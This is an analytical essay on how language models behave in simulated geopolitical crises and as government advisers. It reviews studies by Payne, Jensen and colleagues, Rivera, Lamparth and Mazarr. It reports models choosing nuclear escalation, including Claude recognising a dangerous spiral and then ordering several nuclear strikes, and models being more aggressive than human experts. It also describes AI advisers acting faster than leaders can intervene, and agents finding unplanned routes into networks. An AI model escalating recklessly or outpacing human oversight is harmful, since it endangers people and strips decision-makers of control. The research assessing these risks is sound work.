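The scoring is the strongest reason to doubt Payne's result on concessions. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Conceding therefore loses territory, and nothing in the published rules makes an opponent reward it. The scenarios also discourage concessions. In one, players are told that backing down will make allies defect, and in another, that failing to strike first means certain destruction. In one game, Claude cited the scenario's line "this opportunity may not come again" as an instruction to press its advantage.

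Wording alone probably doesn't explain the models' choices. Payne's models behaved differently from one another under the same rules. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the option of a nuclear strike, nuclear choices increased significantly for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference may reflect the two countries' real situations rather than bias.

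A model might also act more aggressively because the crisis looks like a game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but the models may still have responded as if it were one. Payne had each model play both sides and hid the numerical ranking of the options, which makes it less likely that the results come from one side's role or from the numbers. A model could still have treated the crisis as fiction. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, which guards against a tendency to pick the option in a particular position.

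Simulated crises have no real stakes for models or human players, so the best comparison is between models and people playing the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team made that comparison. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. That study used older models, so it doesn't settle how current models compare with people.

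### When both governments consult an AI

Language models are more likely to advise leaders than to command a nuclear arsenal, which few people propose. Leaders would keep the final decision. In *AI as Strategist* (2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, considers where this advisory role could lead.

Mazarr imagines governments whose AI advisers judge the intentions of other governments that also follow AI advice. The advisers would probe for advantage continuously, trading dozens of moves a day. Leaders might keep the formal right to intervene but be afraid to use it, because by the time they understood one exchange, several more would have happened. He doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely, but points to evidence that people already let AI do their thinking when a task is tiring and uncertain.

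Speed could make even a reliable adviser dangerous. Suppose each move has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious clash through a misunderstanding. Over a 20-day crisis, the chance of a clash is 2% with one move a day and 45% with 30 moves a day. Smaller moves might each carry less risk, and fast communication could clear up some misunderstandings, so the danger depends on whether advisers use their extra speed to probe or to explain.

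Mazarr tried scenarios on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral. He calls this evidence anecdotal. In one of Payne's games, Claude, playing against itself, described the situation as an extremely dangerous spiral and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. In another game, it recognised a similar spiral and de-escalated.

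Giving both governments the same adviser wouldn't reliably prevent this. Claude's game against itself ended after seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting that it was considering nuclear weapons. Each model played itself only once, and the two scenarios differed, so the contrast is weak evidence at best.

### Whether AI advice reveals new moves

An adviser could widen a government's action space in practice by suggesting a move its officials had overlooked. There seems to be room for such suggestions, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulations and reacted to problems after they had appeared.

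Most simulations can't show whether AI models would come up with new moves, because the models choose from a fixed menu. Jensen and colleagues came closest by repeating a small sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 40 of 136 answers and said what they would do instead. For 28 of those 40, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the proposal to the option that model had usually chosen from the original menu. Most proposals combined existing options or added conditions to them.

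The conditions were still useful. In arms control, where the questionnaire offered only cooperation or refusal, all 14 of the models' alternatives were forms of conditional cooperation, such as "we disarm for as long as you do". This shows that models can spot a gap in a questionnaire, but experienced negotiators already use such conditions, so it doesn't show that models can find a move that governments have missed.

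AI agents have found routes into computer networks that the testers hadn't planned. When hacking a network, an agent learns within seconds whether an idea works, but a diplomatic proposal can't be tested until a rival responds. A model could therefore produce hundreds of novel suggestions without anyone knowing which were good. A fair trial would give some teams of officials an AI adviser and others only more time or staff. Experts who didn't know which team had produced which proposal could then judge whether each was new, feasible and better than the alternatives.

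An adviser can also change what leaders do by bringing up a move they already know about. For example, Jensen and colleagues worry that AI tools that often suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal.
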